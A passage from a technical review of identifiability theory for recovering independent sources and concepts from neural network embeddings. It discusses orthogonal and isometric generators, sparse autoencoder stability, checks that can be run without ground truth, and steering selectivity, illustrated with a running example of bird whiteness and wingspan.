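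Because the limit C is fixed, the theorem's guarantee may also need the assumption that the strongest response to each source depends on that source alone. Longer wings change a dark background more if they are white, so the strongest response to wingspan depends on whiteness. The condition permits this, but stretching wingspan separately cannot even out the responses across birds of different whiteness.

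In simulations, Nguyen and Fu compared their method with autoencoders that penalise non-zero or non-orthogonal effects. The table shows mean correlation coefficients for five sources and 60 observed variables.

| Method | Linear mixing | Linear mixing, then a distortion of each variable | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse influence | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Sparse effects | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
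| Orthogonal effects | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The linear mixing used correlated Gaussian sources, which neither PCA nor ICA can generally recover. But Nguyen and Fu designed the mixtures to satisfy their condition at least approximately, and they chose the training settings on separate data with known sources. The result also depended on having many observed variables. For three sources mixed by a neural network, the share of variance explained fell from 0.90 with 40 variables to 0.64 with five, about the same as for a plain autoencoder.

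A simulation of gene activity is a fairer test, because Nguyen and Fu could not enforce the condition there. Five regulators controlled 178 genes, and the method recovered the regulators' levels with a mean correlation coefficient of nearly 1, compared with 0.66 for sparse effects and 0.57 for the plain autoencoder. For photographs, the amount of computation needed to calculate the volume is a problem. Nguyen and Fu estimate that it grows with the cube of the number of observed variables, or with the square in a faster approximation.

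### Orthogonal effects

Gresele and colleagues proposed orthogonal effects for exactly the present problem, a nonlinear mixing of independent sources without an auxiliary variable. They measure violations with the quantity

log‖c₁‖ + … + log‖c_K‖ − log V,

where c₁, …, c_K are the columns of the generator's Jacobian and V is the volume they span. It is zero if the columns are orthogonal and positive otherwise.

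This quantity can detect the scrambling that converts whiteness and wingspan to Gaussian variables, rotates them and converts them back. Suppose the true sources have orthogonal effects of equal, constant strength. The effects of the scrambled sources are still orthogonal for a bird with both sources at 0.5, but for a bird with whiteness 0.9 and wingspan 0.5, they form an angle of about 133 degrees and the quantity is 0.31.

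Gresele and colleagues prove that the Darmois construction gives a positive value whenever the observed variables are dependent. Their proof for the rotation assumes a conformal generator, meaning that the effects of all sources are orthogonal and, within any one image, equally strong. The rotation must also mix at least one non-Gaussian source with others, not just move it to another position. *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2023) considers wrong solutions made by rotating the sources and then applying the Darmois construction. With a conformal generator, these solutions have orthogonal effects only if the rotated sources were already independent.

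In experiments with 1,000 random conformal mixings of two sources, the learned Darmois solutions all had values clearly above zero. Gresele and colleagues then trained models on mixtures of five and seven sources. Most models fitted the data well with or without a penalty on non-orthogonal effects, but those with the penalty recovered the sources better. The true mixings were conformal, so this test does not show how the penalty would perform on photographs.

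Ruling out two known families of wrong answers leaves open whether there are others. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) proves that, for conformal generators, the sources can be recovered up to order, sign, a shift and a common scale if at most one source is Gaussian and the densities meet mild conditions. It also gives a counterexample to such recovery for generators whose effects are only orthogonal.

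Consider images of a small round ball whose position follows a Gaussian distribution around the centre, equally wide in all directions. One model uses the ball's horizontal and vertical position as sources. Another uses its distance from the centre and its direction. In both models the sources are independent, and small changes in the two sources move the ball at right angles to each other, so no collection of such images can show which model is right. Buchholz and colleagues do not consider this a general obstacle because it requires a distribution that looks the same from every direction, much as linear ICA fails only for Gaussian sources.

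They show that one cannot gradually deform the true generator into a wrong one while keeping the effects orthogonal, the distribution of images the same and everything near the limits of the sources' ranges unchanged. Without orthogonality, there are infinitely many such deformations, such as rotating the sources around a central point by an angle that falls to zero towards the edge. But a wrong generator that no gradual deformation reaches could still exist. As of 2026, according to Forré, orthogonal effects are not known to guarantee full identifiability.

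The number of constraints helps explain these differences. For 30 sources, a conformal generator has to satisfy 464 equations at every point and an orthogonal one 435. A volume-preserving generator, which Kim and colleagues assumed when they used observed sources as auxiliaries, has to satisfy only one. Buchholz and colleagues prove that volume preservation is not enough without an auxiliary variable, even if the distribution of the sources is known. They compare volume-preserving maps to stirring a fluid and distance-preserving maps to moving a solid, which can only be turned or shifted.

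Gresele and colleagues argue that orthogonality is plausible for high-dimensional data because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. With 150,000 pixel values, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.003. However, the sources of one object do not act in random directions, since they all change the same small part of the image. The cosine was 0.1 in the earlier example of whiteness and wingspan, and it can be much larger when one of the sources is lighting. Stronger light and whiter plumage both brighten every plumage pixel, so if a bird of uniform colour fills the picture, the two effects are parallel and the cosine is 1.

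### Preserved distances

A generator that preserves distances locally is called a local isometry. Its Jacobian has orthogonal columns of length 1 everywhere, so equal steps along any source change the image by equal amounts. Rolling up a sheet of paper is an isometry, because it bends the sheet without stretching it. If two isometric generators produce the same images, the map τ between their sources also preserves distances, so it can only rotate, reflect or shift them. Linear ICA can then remove the rotation if the sources are independent and non-Gaussian. *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?* (Horan, Richardson and Weiss, 2021) uses this argument to prove that local isometry is sufficient for recovering such sources.

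In *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, Horan and colleagues also report that a spectral method that looks for isometric, non-Gaussian sources consistently found the true ones on many kinds of data. Ordinary autoencoders did not, but they improved when training encouraged isometry. These results agree with the experiments of Locatello and colleagues, in which training without such assumptions did not reliably separate the sources.

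This route requires the images to have more pixels than there are sources. Hyvärinen and colleagues prove that a local isometry between spaces of equal dimension is always linear, apart from a constant shift, and conclude that assuming local isometry is not a meaningful basis for nonlinear ICA in that setting. The same result applies to an encoder with exactly one coordinate per source, so if its composite map h is isometric, h is already linear.

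A ball of fixed size that moves across a plain background nearly satisfies the condition, but one that approaches the camera violates it. Nelson and colleagues' squares of varying size also violated it. Whether the condition holds also depends on the scale on which we measure a source. For example, if equal steps in wingspan change the image by equal amounts, equal steps in the logarithm of wingspan change it by unequal amounts.

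Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, therefore ask what can still be recovered if a generator is only nearly isometric. At each value of the sources, they measure how far the Jacobian and its inverse are from the nearest rotation, then combine these distances over all values. For example, if two sources have orthogonal effects of lengths 1 and 1.1, the distances are 0.10 and 0.09. They prove that if the total is small, one can recover the sources up to a linear map and a small error. A second theorem shows that linear ICA approximately recovers the matrix A from observations of the form Az plus a small nonlinear disturbance. Together, these results extend Horan and colleagues' theorem to nearly isometric generators. The results still assume exactly independent sources and unlimited data, and we cannot tell from their general constants how close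 to isometric a generator of photographs must be.

### A mixture of Gaussians instead of u

Kivva and colleagues, in *Identifiability of Deep Generative Models Without Auxiliary Information* (2022), restrict both the sources and the generator. The sources follow a mixture of Gaussians, and the generator is piecewise linear, like many neural networks. Each image's mixture component acts as an unobserved auxiliary variable. Inside one linear piece, the images are a linear function of the sources, and the density of a Gaussian mixture in any small region determines it everywhere else. Two models that fit the data can therefore differ only by a linear map and a shift. If the sources are independent within each component and their variances change between components by different ratios, one can then separate them as with time segments.

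Piecewise linear functions with enough pieces can approximate any continuous generator, including one with shadows, reflections and soft edges where one object hides another. Buchholz and Schölkopf point out that this flexibility makes the result brittle, since such functions can also approximate the ones that scramble the sources. They generated data from two Gaussian sources with a piecewise linear function that closely approximated a rotation by an angle depending on the distance from the centre. The theorem implies that these sources can be recovered up to a linear map, but the data have almost the same distribution as the sources, so a much simpler model fits almost equally well. Even when they started training a variational autoencoder from the true solution, it ended up with a plain rotation of the data.

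### Some auxiliary variation and some sparsity

Li and colleagues keep an observed u but combine it with a sparse mixing, so that each can help where the other is insufficient. The sources are independent given u, and the learned generator again uses as few links as possible. Suppose that, for two chosen groups of observed variables, s sources affect the first group but not the second. Then 2s + 1 values of u are enough to recover each of these sources up to a separate function, provided that their distributions change with u in sufficiently varied ways.

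For 30 sources, seven values of u are enough instead of 61 if one can choose the groups so that they single out at most three sources at a time. If every source affects every observed variable, one needs all 61 values again. With five values of u and a set of three sources, one can recover the set only as a block, not the sources individually. A source that affects too many variables for structural sparsity may still be identifiable if its distribution changes enough with u.

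Portraits with a fixed layout from a few age groups are closer to this setting than bird photographs are. Strictly, though, the theorem covers neither, because its model has as many observed variables as sources, and an image has many more pixels than sources.

### From a new generator to an existing encoder

The table shows what each restriction recovers and what one would have to fit to use it with an already trained encoder.

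| Restriction | What it recovers | What one would have to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pixels for each source | single sources | a decoder, or an unmixing based on the encoder's gradients |
| Separate pixels for each object | whole objects | a decoder |
| Additive effects | blocks, or single sources if each block has only one | a decoder |
| Interaction asymmetry | whole objects | a decoder |
| Structural sparsity | single sources | a decoder |
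| Diverse influence | single sources | a decoder |
| Orthogonal effects | unknown in general, single sources if conformal | a decoder, or an unmixing based on the encoder's gradients |
| Local isometry | single sources | an isometric map of the images, or of the embeddings if h is isometric |
| Gaussian mixture and piecewise linear mixing | linear mixtures, or single sources under extra conditions | a model of the images or embeddings |

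To fit a decoder, one would keep the encoder fixed and train a nonlinear unmixing r, which turns the embedding e into codes y = r(e), along with a decoder that rebuilds the image from y. If the rebuilt images are perfect and the decoder obeys the restriction, the theorem applies to the codes. Perfect reconstruction requires an embedding that retains everything that varies in the images. A network that identifies bird species may discard the background, and no decoder could then rebuild the photograph.

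For disjoint or orthogonal effects, one can avoid the decoder if the encoder is lazy, meaning that it ignores pixel changes that no source can cause. The formula for a faithful encoder's gradients then becomes

J_f(g(z)) = J_h(z) S(z)⁻¹ J_g(z)ᵀ,

with the Jacobian of h in place of the constant matrix D. Suppose the generator has disjoint mechanisms and one finds a smooth, invertible r whose outputs have disjoint gradients in every image. By the same argument as for a learned generator, each output then depends on a single source. With orthogonal gradients instead, one faces the same open question as Gresele and colleagues. In both cases, the measurements by Bordt and colleagues give little reason to expect that ordinary classifiers are lazy.

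With a nonlinear unmixing, a concept could also be a nonlinear function of the embedding instead of a single direction. For the encoder e₁ = z₁, e₂ = z₂ + z₁², wingspan is e₂ − e₁². A change in wingspan alone moves the embedding along (0, 1) for every bird. But the direction that measures small changes in wingspan is (−2e₁, 1), which is different for a white bird and a dark one, so no single direction can measure wingspan in all birds.

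## How can one tell whether the conditions hold when the true concepts are unknown?

Someone who wants to explain the bird network has the photographs, the encoder and perhaps the species names, but no record of the true sources. They can check several assumptions of the recovery theorems by looking for their consequences in this material. Other assumptions concern only the sources or the unknown image generator, and no calculation on the embeddings can confirm them.

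| Assumption | Check without the true sources |
|---|---|
| The auxiliary variable u changes the sources in enough different ways | rank of the variation that u causes |
| The sources have disjoint or orthogonal effects on the pixels | overlap of the encoder's gradients |
| The method has only one best answer | agreement between independent runs |
| The sources are independent given u | none that could confirm it |
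| The number of sources is known | none |
| The encoder is faithful to the true generator | none that could confirm it |

If a consequence that the assumptions predict is missing, at least one of them is wrong, but finding it doesn't prove they hold, because it may have another cause. Buchholz and Schölkopf note that such assumptions typically hold only approximately for real data, so a check is more useful if it measures how large a violation is.

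### The rank of the variation

One can test the variability condition by training a classifier to predict u from the embedding, then using it to compute the log odds of each value of u against a reference value for many images. These log odds form a table with one row per image and one column per value. After subtracting each column's average, one computes the table's rank, the number of linearly independent columns.

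In the earlier example with two Gaussian sources and three segments, the precisions (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 9) give a rank of 2, which equals the number of sources. The precisions (1, 1), (4, 4) and (9, 9) give a rank of 1, which correctly indicates that the segments cannot distinguish the sources from a rotated version of them. In practice, the classifier's errors give almost every table full rank, so one has to retrain the classifier on other images and check whether the weakest independent pattern reappears.

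The general theorem sets a requirement on the first and second derivatives of the sources' log densities. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) states a similar requirement for sources that influence one another. Nobody can compute these derivatives directly because the sources are unobserved. If the sources are independent given u, the first and second derivatives of the log odds with respect to the embedding have the same rank, but second derivatives in 30 dimensions are very hard to estimate.

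The rank counts the different ways the sources' distributions change between classes, so it can exceed the number of sources that change. A single Gaussian source whose mean and variance both change contributes z and z² to the log odds, which can produce a rank of 2. Dependence between sources within a class can also add to the rank if its strength differs between classes. A rank of 30 would therefore not show that 30 sources vary with the species label, though a rank of 5 would rule that out.

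### The overlap of the gradients

The overlap between the gradients of two concepts depends only on the encoder and M, so anyone with the network can compute it. The search of Leemann and colleagues minimises this overlap, so a low value is expected on the images used for the search. Testing M on other photographs is better, because the same M works for all of them if the assumptions hold. The nonlinear encoder e₁ = z₁, e₂ = z₂ + z₁² needed a different matrix for each level of whiteness, so fitting M separately to dark and to white birds would give two different matrices.

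Testing the orthogonal criterion requires at least three images, because for any two matrices of gradient dot products, some M makes both diagonal, whether or not the sources have orthogonal effects. This is a standard result of linear algebra. In the earlier example with two images, the diagonal entries of G were 0.3 and 0.3 in one image and 0.225 and 0.225 in the other. The solution implies that the two entries are equal in every further image. If a third image gave 0.3 and 0.2, either the encoder would not be faithful or the effects would not be orthogonal.

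Passing the test does not show that the encoder is lazy. The four-pixel encoder that added pixel 1 to pixel 3 and pixel 2 to pixel 4 had disjoint gradients in every image, yet both its coordinates mixed the two sources. Leemann and colleagues say that the quality of their results depends on how badly the images violate the assumptions. Overlap does not measure that violation, because the search can find wrong directions that also have low overlap.

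### Agreement between runs

Locatello and colleagues found no way to pick out well-separated models without the true factors. Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, proposed choosing the models that agree most with others that differ only in their random starting point. They trained six kinds of variational autoencoder at six settings each, from 50 starting points and on three collections of images, for 5,400 models in total. For each pair they compared, they measured how well each coordinate of one model predicted each coordinate of the other. A pair scored highly if every informative coordinate strongly matched just one coordinate in the other model. On the two collections with fully known factors, this method worked about as well for choosing models as measures that use those factors.

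The method rests on two assumptions, which *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020) sets out: separated representations resemble one another up to the order and sign of their coordinates, and entangled ones differ. Duan and colleagues justify the first assumption by the tendency of variational autoencoders to learn coordinates with orthogonal effects on the pixels, and they warn that it may not hold for other models. The second assumption fails for PCA, which returns the same directions on every run even when they mix whiteness with wingspan. In Nelson and colleagues' terms, agreement between runs is evidence of statistical identifiability, not structural identifiability.

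Sparse autoencoders often fail even this test. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained them on embeddings from several vision models, changing only the random seed between four runs. Each run learned a dictionary, which is a set of directions meant to represent concepts. For TopK, a design that keeps a fixed number of entries active, the best one-to-one matching of two DINOv2 dictionaries had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5. Fel and colleagues interpreted this, as a first approximation, to mean that half the concepts recurred and half were new. But the average would be the same if every direction had turned by 60 degrees. They obtained much more stable dictionaries by requiring each entry to be a weighted average of real embeddings. However, restricting the directions can make runs agree more even if it excludes the true ones.

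In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested whether agreement between a method's runs indicates that it has recovered the true dictionary and coefficients. They generated artificial 768-coordinate embeddings from known dictionaries of 3,072 to 12,288 directions, with about 60 active in each embedding. They ran seven methods from three starting points in 16 settings, which differed in dictionary size and in how unevenly the directions occurred. Methods whose runs agreed also tended to recover the truth. The correlation between agreement and recovery was 0.90 for the dictionaries and 0.99 for the coefficients, which measure how strongly each direction is active.

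This is good evidence that disagreement between runs signals failure. It is less informative about correlated concepts, because Choi and colleagues drew and activated the directions independently, so different runs were unlikely to make the same mistake. If white plumage and long wings nearly always occur together, a dictionary with limited capacity may store one direction for both, and every run may do so. Choi and colleagues also note that consistency does not by itself establish recovery.

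Their own method, which replaces the encoder of a sparse autoencoder with a separate optimisation for each embedding, recovered the artificial dictionaries almost perfectly. The table shows how closely runs agreed when applied to the embeddings of two vision models, averaged over nine combinations of dictionary size and sparsity. Matryoshka and BatchTopK are other sparse autoencoder designs.

| Method | CLIP, dictionary | CLIP, coefficients | DINOv2, dictionary | DINOv2, coefficients |
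|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| BatchTopK | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| TopK | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Choi and colleagues' method | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

The best of the three existing methods not shown came within 5 per cent of Choi and colleagues' method on the dictionaries, but all three agreed much less on the coefficients. Choi and colleagues suggest that real embeddings may contain more concepts, with more uneven frequencies, or may not be sparse sums of directions.

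Near-duplicate entries can also inflate the agreement between dictionaries. In one setting with CLIP, leaving out the penalty on similar entries raised agreement from 0.78 to 0.85, but thousands of the 12,288 entries were near duplicates. When Choi and colleagues removed these, agreement fell back to 0.78.

### Agreement across data sets

If a learned feature mixes concepts because they are correlated in one data set, the mixture should change in a data set where the correlation is different. Agreement across data sets is therefore stronger evidence than agreement across random seeds. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) looked for agreement across data sets in text embeddings. Their theory assumes that every embedding is a sparse sum of "atomic" features from one fixed dictionary. They prove that if the features combine in sufficiently varied ways, any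 smaller dictionary that describes the embeddings exactly must use at least twice as many entries for some texts. They also prove that a dictionary too small to hold all the features still recovers the most common ones if no two features always occur together.

From this they derive three predictions, which they tested on two embedding models with 90 million texts and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries:

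- Features should persist as dictionaries grow. About 70 per cent of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 entries had a match in all five larger ones.
- Dictionaries trained on different texts should overlap. Between 26 and 59 per cent of directions had a match, compared with at most 15 per cent for PCA.
- Large dictionaries should contain both general and specific features. For labelled hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, recovery at every level was best with 65,536 or 131,072 entries.

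The theory could have failed these tests, which makes them more informative than a search for plausible examples. But Peng and colleagues counted two directions as matching at a cosine similarity of 0.7, or an angle of about 45 degrees. If an encoder stored whiteness and wingspan at right angles, the direction for whiteness would count as a match for an equal mixture of the two, because their similarity would be 0.71. The matches are far closer than chance, but not close enough to show that a direction tracks only one source. All this evidence comes from text models, and image embeddings may behave differently.

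### What the embeddings cannot settle

If no set of coordinates is independent within every species, the sources cannot be independent given the species. If such a set exists, the sources may still be dependent, because the coordinates may be mixtures of them, like the sum and difference of whiteness and wingspan in the earlier example with correlated traits. Evidence for conditional independence has to come from outside the embeddings, for instance from biologists who know whether sex or age affects both traits.

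The number of sources is equally hard to establish, and sometimes has no single correct value. In the electrical circuit of Joshi and colleagues, temperature, resistance, current and voltage can each be measured separately. But temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current determine voltage, so only two of the four can vary freely. Joshi and colleagues regard a description with all four quantities and one with only temperature and current as equally valid. The choice depends on the purpose of the description, which cannot be inferred from the representation.

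Sparse dictionaries raise the same difficulty. Choi and colleagues found one entry for golden retrievers in a small CLIP dictionary, and six related entries in a dictionary four times the size, for features such as fur, tails and muzzle shape. In Peng and colleagues' 4,096-entry dictionary, one entry responded both to mathematical transformations and to the Transformers films, but their largest dictionary separated the two. The retriever entry is less specific than the six related entries, while the "transform" entry mixes two concepts. Someone who had only the small dictionaries could not tell from their stability which entries would split.

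Whether the encoder is faithful depends on the generator's Jacobian, which nobody knows for photographs.

### Renderers and held-out attributes

Rendering software is a generator that one can inspect. One can lengthen a bird's wings slightly, render the bird again and subtract one image from the other to find which pixels wingspan affects. One can then measure how much the sources' effects overlap, whether each source moves the embedding in a straight line, and how much of the encoder's gradient lies outside the changes the sources can cause. This makes faithfulness testable, but only on rendered images, to which an encoder trained on photographs may respond differently. Fel and colleagues use another artificial test, in which a dictionary has to separate the components of synthetic image mixtures.

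Even when the sources are known, a score can mislead. The encoder e₁ = 2z₁ + z₂, e₂ = z₁ + z₂ mixes whiteness and wingspan in both coordinates. If the sources have equal variances, its mean correlation coefficient is 0.80 when they are independent and 0.98 when their correlation is 0.9. Joshi and colleagues prove that this measure approaches 1 for entangled encoders as the correlation between sources grows. In one of their tests, where the representation had half as many coordinates as there were samples, random noise scored 0.83. The DCI score, another measure, was perfect for an encoder that had lost nine of ten factors. They recommend always reporting the score of pure noise for comparison.

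For real photographs, the nearest substitute for known sources is a list of attributes not used in the search, such as the 312 bird attributes that Leemann and colleagues used. By Joshi and colleagues' approximation, the largest of m chance correlations over n samples is about √(2 log m / n). For 312 unrelated attributes and 200 species this is 0.24, so even noise would appear to match some attribute. Correlated attributes are also a problem, since a direction that mixes whiteness and wingspan can match either one. Testing the directions on birds that break the correlation, such as white birds with short wings, would help.

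Choi and colleagues compared their dictionaries with labels from six image collections, including textures and kinds of food. They scored how well a few dictionary entries picked out each category, with 1 being perfect. With five entries per category, their method scored 0.55 on CLIP and 0.50 on DINOv2, while the best existing methods scored 0.57 and 0.54. With one entry, it was best on CLIP, at 0.52 against 0.49, but not on DINOv2. More consistent dictionaries did not reliably match the categories people use any better.

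### Do isolated concepts stay isolated when one changes them?

Moving a network's activations along a direction that tracks one concept can still change several concepts. Mueller and colleagues tested this in language models, where they could generate sentences with known properties. Each of the 382,459 training sentences was labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain, such as science or fantasy. They varied the correlation between particular labels, such as positive sentiment and science, and trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

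Most features predicted only one concept, but each concept was typically spread over about ten. Linear probes trained with labels identified the concepts better than any unsupervised method until the correlation reached about 0.9. Mueller and colleagues then set the best feature for each concept to five times its largest normal value and measured the effect on every concept in the network's last layer. They define selectivity as the change in the intended concept divided by the sum of the changes in the others. The table gives the averages for Pythia-70M when the correlation in the training data was 0.1.

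| Sparse autoencoder | Selectivity |
|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.84 |
| Trained on differences between pairs of sentences | 0.29 |

A selectivity of 0.29 means the side effects add up to more than three times the intended effect. They are spread over about eight other values, such as "past tense", so each is roughly two fifths as large as the intended effect. The effect of pushing two features at once was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so interactions between features do not explain the side effects.

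These results cover four categorical concepts in two language models, and an image encoder might do better. But they show that a good score for predicting concepts is not enough to justify a claim about changing them, so anyone who plans to steer a network has to test the steering itself.

### The case for an empirically grounded theory

Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that identifiability theory should base its assumptions on observation. They write about self-supervised learning, which trains encoders without labels. Theorems about this kind of learning rely on unlimited data and perfect training, and they commonly use models of augmentation that do not describe heavy cropping. The theory also does not explain why a network's starting values matter, or why layers before the last often give more useful features.

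They call for a broader framework, Singular Identifiability Theory, which they describe as a blueprint for research, not a finished theory. It would cover training on finite data and start from realistic models of how images arise. Klindt and colleagues set one precedent in their work on natural video by measuring how objects move before choosing a distribution for the changes.

Reizinger and colleagues also want better tests, and ask for rendered image collections on the scale of ImageNet with every source recorded. Accuracy on ImageNet can refute only claims about sources that matter for the classes. If orientation does not matter for the classes, an embedding that captures it will score no higher than one that misses it. ImageNet-X marks individual factors, but only with yes-or-no labels.

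Reizinger and colleagues answer sceptics who credit recent progress mostly to larger models and more data by arguing that more data sometimes helps only because it brings supposedly unfamiliar test cases into the training set. Their argument is stronger for concept discovery than for prediction. Accurate predictions can show that a network is useful without a theorem, but they do not show that one of its directions measures a single concept.

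### Sources that the classifier does not use

The theorems are about recovering the factors that generated the photographs, but an explanation should describe what the classifier relies on, which can be different. For example, the skin-cancer classifier had not learned to rely on the microscope lens in Rane and colleagues' test photographs.

Once the sources are recovered, one can work out which of them a classifier uses. Suppose an encoder outputs e₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ and e₂ = z₁ + z₂, where z₁ is whiteness and z₂ is wingspan, and the classifier's score for a species is e₁ − e₂. This score equals z₁, so the classifier relies on whiteness and ignores wingspan. Someone who took e₁ and e₂ for the concepts would report that two concepts affect the score in opposite directions. The calculation is exact for the layer before the final scores, and for earlier layers one can change a source and observe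 the output.

Part of the objection remains. If a classifier relies only on the sum of whiteness and wingspan, that sum describes its behaviour more simply than the two sources do. Fel and colleagues test whether dictionaries recover the directions a classifier uses for its classes. A method that separates the sources perfectly could do badly on this test, because the direction for a species usually combines several traits.

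### Sources that nobody recognises

An identified source may also be something that no one would call a concept. People tend to describe colour by hue and saturation, but amounts of red, green and blue serve equally well, as Duan and colleagues point out. Both descriptions produce the same images, but reordering the sources and transforming each one separately cannot convert one description into the other, because hue depends on red, green and blue together. If the amounts of red, green and blue vary independently in the data, a method that relies on independence will return those three. An evaluation against hue and saturation would then score a correct answer as wrong.

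The theorems guarantee that a direction tracks one source, but they don't supply a name for it. To find one, one can look at the images that score highest and lowest, or compare the scores with known attributes. An unfamiliar but unmixed direction does less harm than a mixture with a familiar name, such as a "darkness" score that also measures glowing light. Leemann and colleagues also cite some evidence that separation helps people, from earlier work on generative models in which users' understanding was strongly linked to how well the representation separated the factors. They leave for future research whether better concepts improve the explanations built on them.
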